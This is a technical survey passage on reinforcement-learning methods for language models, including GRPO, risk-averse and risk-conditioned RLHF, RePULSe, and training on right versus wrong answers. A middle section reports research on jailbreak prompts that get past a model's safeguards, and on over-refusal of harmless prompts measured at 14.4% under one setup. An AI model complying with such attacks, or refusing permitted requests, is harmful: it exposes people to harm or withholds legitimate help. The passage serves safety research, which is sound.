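The simplest remedy is to drop groups in which every attempt gets the same score and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. Adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The researchers added it last, after several other changes, so the gain may depend partly on those. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

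*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects training questions by their learnability, p(1 − p). The method takes four times as many questions as it needs, attempts each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest learnability. With GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 35.5% to 37.1%, and the model reached the baseline's best accuracy in two-thirds of the steps. With another algorithm, it needed less than a third of the steps. The extra sampling added about 27% to the time per step in one setup and about 2.5% in another. But a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning barely improved, even though the method still found plenty of questions with high learnability.

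Both approaches leave the hardest prompts out of training. The model's success rate on them may even fall in the meantime, since *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others, and that this tends to happen with problems whose initial success rates are low. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives difficult prompts more attempts instead of dropping them. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 answers has a 47% chance of containing both successes and failures, compared with 8% for a group of eight. If the success rate is close enough to zero, though, no practical number of attempts will be enough.

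### Getting a signal from all-wrong groups

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, He and colleagues add made-up "virtual" rewards before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. Adding one virtual reward of 0.1 to eight returns of zero gives each failure an advantage of −0.35, about the same as in a group with one real success. But because the virtual reward doesn't belong to any answer, the update lowers the probability of all eight answers without directly raising that of a better one. The method reduced the share of groups without a signal to 11–18% and improved accuracy by 4–6 percentage points. It also adjusts groups in which every answer is correct, so the gain does not come only from failures.

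A non-zero update doesn't always help. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) describes an experiment with RL-ZVP, a method that gives more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about. When the researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model only on uniform groups, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 62.3% to 61.3%. They argue that the method can reinforce mistakes because uncertainty doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the answer.

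Other methods use correct answers from a stronger model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised fine-tuning on these answers, but only for prompts on which every attempt failed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts them in the prompt instead. The prompt includes one correct answer from the stronger model and one wrong answer from the smaller model, neither labeled as right or wrong, and the smaller model then writes a new group of answers. This makes it more likely that some of the new answers will be correct, and GRPO can compare them as usual. A second type of prompt lists the smaller model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong.

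| Average score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model | 16 vision-language tests | 10 language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 25.2 |
| GRPO, repeating hard questions | 45.5 | 28.7 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 50.3 | 33.1 |

The gains were smaller for larger models. The method also covers any question the model gets wrong more than half the time, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from questions it never solved.

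### Attacks that the model never resists

A red-teamer who keeps the prompts that most reliably cause failures is selecting by 1 − p, the failure rate. Unlike a walled-off goal, these prompts are rarely unsolvable, because the model can almost always refuse. But if it never refuses in training, GRPO has no safe response to reinforce. A prompt that the model always handles safely gives no signal either, though there may be little left to fix there.

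*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses this result to justify dropping both kinds of prompt from safety training. This saves computation, but training then never directly corrects the model's responses to attacks that always work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that half of all groups of eight responses to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts, the unsafe responses also became more varied during training. They attribute this to the other terms in the objective, which are all that still affect the model when the advantages are zero. In their setup, these were a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. They prove that if every response within reach is unsafe, the two terms together spread probability more evenly among them. With the equal weights they used, two unsafe responses that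 start at 90% and 10% would move towards 75% and 25%. Training without an entropy bonus would not have this effect.

They then compared remedies on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their error measure averages the rate of harmful responses on three tests with the rate of over-refusal on a fourth.

| Method | Average safety error |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 15.5% |
| Three general remedies for uniform groups | 16.1–16.5% |
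| Chen and colleagues' full method | 1.9% |
| Full method without safe reference answers | 4.7% |

The general remedies did no better than plain GRPO. The full method adds supervised training on a safe reference answer for every harmful prompt, so the model has something to imitate even when all its own responses are unsafe. It also drops the responses with the least informative advantages and includes terms that protect behaviour on harmless prompts. Without those terms, the model refused 14.4% of harmless test prompts, compared with 1.2% under the full method.

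A model that appears never to resist an attack may still resist one occasionally. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 rewritten versions that had got past its safeguards. They note that most groups of sampled responses were nearly uniform, but GRPO still raised the refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%, presumably because the model occasionally refused and training reinforced those refusals.

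Their reward also graded refusals by quality, giving each at least 0.55, while complying scored zero. The model could therefore still learn which of eight refusals was best, but it could not learn from eight harmful answers, which all scored zero. To make the refusals more consistent, the researchers sampled many responses to each rewritten request and fine-tuned the model on its best refusal. If it never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

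## Tail-risk training of language models

Researchers developed tail-risk training mostly on mazes, driving and games. A batch for a language model usually contains many different prompts, so developers can define the worst fraction α in two ways. They can rank all the responses in a batch together (CVaR across prompts), or sample many responses to each prompt and rank each set separately (CVaR within a prompt).

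The choice affects which successes a method discards. Suppose a batch contains two responses to a friendly prompt and two to a hostile one, with these returns:

| Prompt | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 | 1 |
| Hostile | −1 | −3 |

At a risk level of 50%, ranking across prompts selects both responses to the hostile prompt. The model can still learn which of the two is better, but it learns nothing from the friendly prompt. Ranking within each prompt selects the worse response to each prompt, with returns of 1 and −3, and discards the better one.

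A prompt is a condition that the model doesn't control, like the guard in the Guarded Maze, and the response is the model's choice. If returns depend mostly on the prompt, ranking across prompts does roughly what Greenberg and colleagues recommended, which is to concentrate on hard conditions but keep the best responses to them. Ranking within a prompt compares responses under identical conditions, so an easy prompt can't make a poor response look good. But ranking this way always excludes the best responses to each prompt.

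### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted soft-risk scheduling to RLHF. They were concerned that if a developer only limits average harm, very good responses can offset toxic ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text.
2. In each iteration, sample 128 prompts, generate one response to each and score the responses with a fixed reward model.
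3. For the first 30 iterations, train on all 128 responses with PPO.
4. After that, drop the highest-scoring responses, a few more each time, until only the worst fraction α remains.

The first and third steps ensure that the model learns from good responses before training narrows.

In the film-review task, the target risk level α was 40% and training lasted 194 iterations. The number of selected responses fell from 128 to 52 by the 185th iteration, so only about the last ten iterations used the target level. Over the whole run, the optimiser received about 73% of the responses. The standard method in the Guarded Maze was much more selective, using at most 5%.

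The researchers used three text-completion tasks. In one, the model continued film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. In the other two, it continued Wikipedia discussion comments (Jigsaw) or web text (RealToxicityPrompts) and earned reward for avoiding toxicity. The table shows scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better. It also shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of human text, so lower is better.

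| Task and model | Tail score, ordinary RLHF | Tail score, risk-averse RLHF | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 147.3 | 155.2 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 22.1 | 23.0 |

The GPT-2 model had 117 million parameters, and its tail scores are averages over three training runs. The largest improvement, 0.72 on film reviews, is the least certain of the three. Scores varied so much between runs that this difference is only about twice its standard error. The two toxicity improvements are smaller but much more consistent. GPT-J had 6 billion parameters, but the researchers trained it only once with each method, and on only 70% of the training data because of a 24-hour limit on computing time.

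Perplexity was 4–7% higher than with ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the risk-averse model made more aggressive changes to achieve its higher scores. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might also have raised both scores and perplexity, but they did not report that comparison.

The scores are also limited as measures of safety, because the same classifier supplied the reward and graded the test. In one example, a review called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continued by praising the acting. The classifier counts this as a success, but a reader might see it as a contradiction.

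### Whether the dropped responses mattered

The prompt has a large effect on the score in these tasks. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 averaged −0.04 over all the film-review prompts but −2.59 on the tail prompts. Ranking across prompts therefore probably selected many responses because the prompt was negative rather than because the model answered badly.

Suppose the returns are roughly normally distributed, and prompt difficulty and response quality contribute to them independently. If difficulty accounts for three-quarters of the variance, it also accounts for three-quarters of the gap in return between the selected responses and the average response. The method would then mostly give the model extra training on hard prompts, including on its best answers to them.

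The high-scoring responses dropped in risk-averse training do not seem to have been very valuable. With GPT-J, the average score over all film-review prompts rose from 1.01 with ordinary RLHF to 1.24 with risk-averse training. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average rose from 4.29 to 4.58. If the dropped responses had taught the model much that it could not learn elsewhere, the average should have fallen.

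A comparison of risk levels on film reviews with GPT-2 points the same way:

| Iterations on the full batch | Risk level α | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.62 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 40% | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 30 | 30% | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 20% | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the average score, although perplexity also rose.

The first two rows don't show whether the early full-batch phase is necessary, because their schedules are almost the same. Even when that phase lasts only one iteration, the method narrows the batch gradually until the 185th iteration, and at the 30th it still uses 116 of the 128 responses. The benefit of the schedule is untested here because Chaudhary and colleagues report no run that uses the final risk level from the start.

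Other parts of the method also give the model information about success. The initial fine-tuning uses only positive text, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version throughout training. But this fine-tuning raised GPT-2's tail score on film reviews only from −2.61 to −2.47, and most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Few reviews that begin with harsh criticism end with praise, so imitating positive reviews probably teaches a model little about how to continue a negative one.

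PPO also gives some of the selected responses a positive weight, which makes them more likely. The standard CVaR gradient never does this. In risk-averse RLHF, PPO compares each response with a learned prediction of its return, then shifts the differences so that they average zero, which leaves some of them positive. This helps when the response is a good answer to a hard prompt, but when it is only a less bad answer to an ordinary prompt, training reinforces a mistake.

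### Risk-conditioned RLHF

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR separately to each prompt's responses. Each update samples 32 responses to each of eight prompts. A small neural network predicts a threshold, η, for each combination of prompt and risk level. The threshold should settle where a fraction α of the responses fall below it, so it rises when too few do and drops when too many do. With 32 responses and α at 10%, for example, three responses below the threshold push it up and four push it down.

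The weight of each response in the policy update is

- η, if the return R is above η
- η − (η − R + c)/α, if R is at or below η

Here R includes the KL penalty, and c is the penalty's strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05. Suppose α is 20% and η is 2. Responses with returns of 3 and 10 both have a weight of 2. A response with a return of 1 has a weight of 2 − 1.05/0.2 = −3.25.

Good responses therefore stay in the update, but they all get the same weight, so the model learns to prefer them to bad responses without learning which good response is best. Apart from the KL penalty term, this method is return capping with a separate learned cap for each prompt.

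The weight of a good response can also be negative. On the toxicity task, rewards run from −1 to 0, so η is normally negative too. Like a baseline, this shared constant doesn't change the average update, which depends on the difference between the weights of good and bad responses.

The method trains one model for many risk levels, α. It chooses α at random from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a small set of extra parameters adjusts the model to the chosen value. A developer can then select any level in this range when using the model.

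Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, with five training runs. Their tasks included film reviews, toxicity, and a safety task covering 19 categories of harm. They sampled 64 responses to each test prompt and averaged the scores of the worst fraction. The table shows the safety results, where higher scores are safer.

| Training | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
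|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single risk-conditioned model performed almost as well as models trained separately for each risk level. To check the reward model, the researchers also had another language model, Gemma 4, judge the responses. Across the three tasks, Gemma 4 picked the responses of the separately trained models in 49–56% of comparisons.

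Comparing risk-averse RLHF at different risk levels is more relevant to what successes can teach. Training at a risk level of 10% greatly improved the worst 20% of responses compared with training at 90%. It also did slightly better on the worst 80%, so focusing on failures did not reduce broader performance. The toxicity results show the same pattern. On film reviews, training at 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, compared with 0.89 for training at 90%, which may reflect a trade-off. But the standard deviations were about 0.25, so the difference could be due to chance.

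When Liu and colleagues trained their method at one risk level at a time, it usually beat risk-averse RLHF. They suggest that selecting only the worst responses is less effective than their gradient. The comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping successes, because the test measured CVaR within each prompt, which their method optimises directly, while the published algorithm for risk-averse RLHF ranks responses across prompts. Isolating that effect would require optimising the same tail objective with and without successes.

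Their method also uses each risk level from the first update instead of narrowing to it gradually, and it still works well at 10%. Gradual narrowing may therefore be unnecessary when good responses keep some weight. The classifiers also give graded scores, which makes a flat tail, where the worst responses all score the same, unlikely.

The researchers report similar results for Pythia-2.8B on all three tasks and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the safety task. But the Llama figures are surprisingly close to those for Pythia-70M, a model less than a hundredth of the size. Before training, Llama scored −2.70 on the worst 20% of responses and Pythia-70M scored −2.83. After risk-averse training at 10%, Llama scored 8.59 and Pythia-70M scored 8.48. The gap between the two was also 0.11 points for the other fixed-risk models. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters should normally start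 out much safer than a small model without that training, so the Llama result needs replication.

### Training a second model to find failures

Even a risk level of 10% covers outcomes far more common than the rare disasters that motivate much safety training. At a risk level of 0.01%, a developer would need to sample 10,000 responses to a prompt to expect one in the tail. If the model fails less often than that, ranking its responses mostly identifies the worst of many acceptable answers.

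Zhao and colleagues address this with RePULSe, the method described earlier that samples low-reward outputs and makes them less likely. It keeps ordinary reinforcement learning on all the model's responses and trains a second model, the proposal model, to produce failures. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The method gives more weight to responses that have low rewards and that the main model is relatively likely to produce.
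3. These weighted responses train the proposal model to find more failures of the same kind.
4. The main model writes its own responses, and the method computes an ordinary policy-gradient update from them.
5. The method adds a second term to this update, which lowers the probability of the weighted responses from the proposal model.

The ideal proposal model would produce each response with a probability proportional to

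π(response | prompt) × exp(−k × reward)

where π is the main model and k controls how strongly the method favours low rewards. Suppose the main model gives a good response with a reward of 2 in 99.9% of cases and a bad one with a reward of −2 in the other 0.1%. With k = 5, the ideal proposal model gives the bad response more than 99.999% of the time. Ordinary sampling would find it about once in a thousand attempts.

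The factor π matters because a response the main model would never give is not worth suppressing. As the main model learns to avoid one failure, the target shifts towards others that are still likely. Zhao and colleagues also chose a training objective that encourages the proposal model to cover many kinds of failure instead of repeating the easiest one.

For a single prompt, the extra term has the same average effect as subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls. A developer could apply such a penalty without a proposal model, but it would affect training only when the main model produced a failure, so the update would be much noisier.

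An earlier version of RePULSe used the average reward of the bad samples as the baseline. This made bad samples with above-average reward more likely, and the main model quickly learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. The researchers solved this by lowering the probability of every bad sample. Risk-averse RLHF could have a similar problem if it selected mostly bad answers to ordinary prompts, because PPO also gives positive weights to some of the selected responses.

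### Results for RePULSe

In the two-token experiment described earlier, ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of swear words but then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it. The answers were so short that the researchers could calculate this probability exactly, without relying on a test to catch rare failures.

The similar average rewards in that experiment are weaker evidence that the model stayed useful. Training used no KL penalty, and by the end the model typically completed "This man is a" with phrases such as "member member", which passed the toxicity classifier but were not good English.

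Zhao and colleagues then used two more realistic settings, with 20,000 training prompts that mixed adversarial and ordinary requests. Both included a KL penalty.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which a response counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
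| Test responses | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with alternatives including PPO, penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe in which the main model supplied its own bad samples. They plotted average return against the rate of bad responses. In the first setting, RePULSe offered the best trade-off when the developer wanted a very low rate of bad responses. In the second, it improved the trade-off more generally. They consider risk-averse RLHF similar to the version in which the main model supplied its own bad samples, but they did not test it directly.

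Measuring CVaR gave similar results, at a risk level of 0.01% in the first setting and 0.3% in the second. These levels are much closer to rare failures than those in the experiments on risk-averse and risk-conditioned RLHF, which were all 10% or higher. They also leave few responses to measure, since the worst 0.01% of 50,000 responses is only five per training run.

Once training has nearly converged, a trade-off between average return and safety is unavoidable here. The KL penalty discourages the model from completely abandoning anything the starting model might say, so the policy with the highest average return, after subtracting the penalty, still produces some bad responses. Any policy that produces fewer bad responses than this one, or than the safest of several tied for the highest return, must have a lower return.

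Each step of RePULSe takes about twice as much computation as a step of the other methods because it needs two sets of responses, one from the main model and one from the proposal model. To account for this, the researchers gave every method the same total number of responses. RePULSe therefore made two passes through the training prompts while the other methods made four, and its main model received half as many updates. Its advantage was larger when all the methods made two passes.

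RePULSe did less well when ordinary training could still improve the model a lot. With weaker KL penalties, the models took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat methods that also made two passes, but it fell far behind those that made four. The extra computation is therefore more useful late in training, when failures are rare. This matches the earlier calculation of what training loses by discarding successes or failures.

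Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the weight of the failure term gradually during training. In a version of the two-token experiment, the final behaviour depended almost entirely on the final weight, so changing it gradually made little difference. This result is less surprising than it would be in the Guarded Maze, because RePULSe trains on the model's good responses at every step.

The researchers also tested whether the models could resist an automated attack. RePULSe appeared to make the attack succeed less often, but the test used only ten prompts.

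It is unclear whether the method would work for the largest models. The proposal model has to keep finding new failures as the main model changes, and it has little to learn from if the main model rarely fails at the start. The developer would also have to keep the proposal model secure, because it is trained to behave badly.

### Which methods discard successes

| Method | Ranking of responses | Good responses in the policy update | Source of failures |
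|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse RLHF | Across prompts | Gradually dropped | The model's own responses |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Within each prompt | Kept, all with the same weight | The model's own responses |
| RePULSe | None | Kept, with their ordinary weights | A second model |

Only risk-averse RLHF discards successes. By the end of training, it drops the best 60% of each batch on film reviews and the best 80% on Jigsaw. Risk-conditioned RLHF keeps successes but ignores how good they are. RePULSe adds failures to the full signal from ordinary training, so it loses none of the information in the successes, but it needs extra computation to find the failures.

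## What language models learn from right and from wrong answers

Risk-averse RLHF changes several things at once, so its results can't isolate what the model would have learned from the dropped responses. A cleaner test is to train one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong answers, then compare both with a copy trained on all the answers. Researchers have run this test mostly on mathematics and logic problems, where an automatic checker can label each final answer. Safety training rarely has such clear labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

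In some experiments, training on wrong answers alone works almost as well as training on both right and wrong answers, while in others it teaches the model nothing or does harm. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the model could already solve the problems, for a reason visible in the update to a single token.

### The update to one token

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If a token appears in a right answer and the step size is 1, a policy-gradient step raises that token's logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other token's logit by that token's own probability. If the answer is wrong, the step lowers the first logit and raises the others by the same amounts.

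The numbers below are invented for illustration. A model is choosing the next step of a solution from three tokens, two of which lead to a right answer.

| Next step | Before | After reinforcing the common right step | After suppressing the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| Right, common | 30% | 59% | 44% |
| Right, unusual | 10% | 9% | 12% |

When a model's possible next steps are a common right one, an unusual right one and a wrong one, reinforcing the common right step gives it most of the probability and makes the unusual one slightly less likely. Suppressing the wrong step makes both right steps more likely, and the common one gains more because the model already gave it a higher probability.

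Now suppose the model hardly knows the right step.

| Next step | Before | After reinforcing the right step | After suppressing the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong step | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Second wrong step | 39% | 43% | 58% |
| Right | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Suppressing one mistake mostly makes the other mistake more likely. It barely raises the probability of the right step, which a single example of that step would have quadrupled.

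When the samples are fresh, the two kinds of update must still agree on average. The right step appears in one attempt in 100 and raises its own logit by 0.99. Wrong steps appear in the other 99 and raise the right step's logit by 0.01 each time. But a training run has a finite number of samples, and noise from everything else in the wrong answers can easily obscure changes of 0.01.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive this asymmetry and two further consequences. First, a wrong solution contains plenty of sound grammar and arithmetic, but suppressing the solution hardly affects tokens the model is almost sure of. At a probability of 99.9%, a token's logit falls by only 0.001. Second, wrong-only training stops changing the model's answers to a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong, while right-only training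 keeps reinforcing solutions the model has already mastered.

### Where wrong answers alone were enough

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the researchers updated it using only the right answers, only the wrong ones, or both. They measured Pass@k, which is how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was right. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with harder problems than MATH.

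| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

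With one attempt at each MATH problem, wrong-only training gained 12.5 points, almost as much as the 13.4 points from PPO. Right-only training did worse than no training when the model had 256 attempts. It had concentrated probability on solutions the model found early, and the model lost others that would have solved some of the harder problems. The AIME results with 256 attempts are less certain, because the competition has only 30 problems and a 6.7-point difference amounts to two problems.

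A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers or skip it. With the reasoning mode on, the model already scored 94.5% on MATH. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Wrong-only training raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while right-only training brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, so training only had to make it available in the other mode, and suppressing mistakes was enough to do that.

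However, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of wrong-only training. The version that kept right answers at one-tenth weight did not have this problem, so reinforcing right answers even slightly seems to help over a long run.

### Where wrong answers alone taught nothing

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such results depend on how well the model can already do the task. They repeated the comparison in 300-step runs with a general Qwen model and a Llama model, on mathematics and SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated logic puzzle.

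| Model and test | Before | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

On mathematics, training worked about equally well whichever kind of answer the researchers removed. On the puzzles, which both models almost always got wrong at first, training only on wrong answers produced no gain, while training only on right answers produced a bit less than 60% of the full gain for Qwen and about 60% for Llama.

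This result fits the second token example and the earlier variance argument that, at a success rate of 1.5%, discarding successes requires roughly 67 times as many episodes for the same precision. Wrong-only training might therefore have made some progress on SynLogic in a much longer run, if it stayed stable. The variance argument doesn't explain why right-only training also fell well short of full training. One possible reason is a loss of variety, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

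Wu and colleagues use a model's Pass@k score on a task before training to predict the outcome, but the prediction is imperfect. They classify Llama as weak at mathematics, yet on MATH500 it gained slightly more from wrong answers than from right ones. Llama could already solve about a third of those problems, which may have been enough for it to learn from wrong answers.

Some of the success of wrong-only training on mathematics could come from answers that Qwen had seen before. Given the first 60% of the text of a MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because wrong-only training also raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2 on a set of problems about unfamiliar mathematical operations, where neither model reproduced any text.

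### Where either kind alone did harm

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared three models with different training histories on mathematics alone.

| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | Some improvement | Some improvement | Most improvement |
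| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Learned to guess answers without reasoning | Began to produce garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

Both failures of Qwen3-8B-Base are extreme versions of the token-level asymmetry. Right-only training favoured ever shorter solutions until only the final answer was left. Wrong-only training kept taking probability away from likely tokens, and some of that probability went to nonsensical ones. When the model had 32 attempts, wrong-only training matched full training only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues used.

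The result for the DeepSeek model conflicts with the finding of Mu and colleagues that wrong answers alone can rival both kinds together. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Right answers only | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Both | 54.4 | 64.7 |

Right-only training did some harm here too, but wrong-only training did not.

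The two experiments removed answers differently. Mu and colleagues computed each answer's GRPO advantage from its whole group before dropping the right answers, so the right answers still affected how much each mistake counted. A mistake counted for more when most of its group was right, and for nothing when the whole group was wrong. Tang and colleagues describe an objective that penalises every wrong answer equally, including answers to problems the model never solves.

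They also divided each batch into 16 smaller updates, while Zhu and colleagues used four. Their later updates therefore used failures from an older version of the model, which risks the overcorrection described earlier. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but the training data and maximum answer length also differed, and no one has tested these factors separately.

Mu and colleagues also tried a schedule that reverses soft-risk scheduling. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on wrong answers for the first two stages, then on both right and wrong answers in the last. The model averaged 49.6 over ten tests, compared with 47.5 for standard training, which uses both kinds of answer throughout, and 49.0 for training only on wrong answers throughout. Nearly all of the gain over standard training came from a science test and from prompts with distracting text added.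 The schedule did no better on the competition problems most like the training data.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues found the best balance by giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. They then developed a method that weights individual tokens. Early in training, it doubles the weight of the least likely fifth of tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong answers, because both changes keep the model's output varied. This extra weight disappears by step 200 of 300. For all three models, average scores on five tests were 3 to 5 points higher than with DAPO. This evidence favours giving wrong answers more weight while still training on right ones.

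### Near-misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a much larger effect of wrong answers, but in multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with right answers and another copy on questions with wrong answers. The second copy learns to imitate mistakes. To choose an answer, the method computes

score = log-probability from the right-answer copy − log-probability from the wrong-answer copy

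and picks the option with the highest score. Because the two copies are separate, the researchers could vary the number of right and wrong examples independently.

Hamdan and Yuret trained Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 school science questions from the ARC test. Training on right answers alone raised its accuracy gradually, from 60% to 66%. Adding a copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%, and most of the increase came suddenly, between about 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong examples added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right examples added less than one on average. They estimate that in this phase, each wrong example improved accuracy about ten times as much as each right one. The method worked about as well when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on right answers.

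A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much of the science needed for other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to answers that merely sounded plausible. The copy trained on wrong answers made plausible mistakes more likely and right answers less likely, even though it had never trained on a right answer. Subtracting its score therefore separated right answers from plausible mistakes.

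Accuracy improved most when the wrong answers were options from the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. Unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy only to about 70%. Its gain over training on right answers alone was about a quarter of the gain from same-question options.

The wrong-answer copy might also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, without learning any science. This can't fully explain its advantage, because wrong options from other ARC questions have the same style but helped less than those from the same question. A more basic limitation is that the method only ranks existing answers and can't easily generate new ones, so its tenfold advantage may not carry over to ordinary training.

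In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near-misses in models that write their own solutions. They trained a separate model to produce solutions that looked well reasoned but ended in a wrong answer. In one example, a reward model rated such a solution slightly above a correct one. They then paired these solutions with right answers from the model they wanted to improve, and trained that model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

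| Average of seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong answers | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

Only the plausible mistakes improved all three models, but the gains were small (0.2 to 0.6 points) and could partly be chance. The damage from ordinary mistakes was larger in the 3-billion-parameter model, at almost 4 points. Di and colleagues suggest that the ordinary mistakes are too easy to tell apart from right answers. Most were obvious errors of logic, while the plausible solutions more often relied on a false fact or theorem in otherwise coherent reasoning.

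A model can also turn a near-miss into a right answer. The method in *Learning from Failures* (2026) has a model try to correct its own failed attempts, and the model is more likely to succeed when the attempt was close. Training can then reinforce the corrected answer, whereas the original failure didn't identify an answer to make more likely.

### NFT: both kinds of answer in one model

Hamdan and Yuret needed a second copy of the model to represent mistakes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, do the same job with a single model. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, relies on the fact that a model's answers to a question are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If r is the fraction that are right, then

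old model = r × (its right answers) + (1 − r) × (its wrong answers)

where each term in brackets is a probability distribution over answers. The new model should match the distribution of right answers. Rearranging the equation gives the distribution of wrong answers that any new model implies:

implied wrong answers = (old model − r × new model) / (1 − r)

Training repeats four steps:

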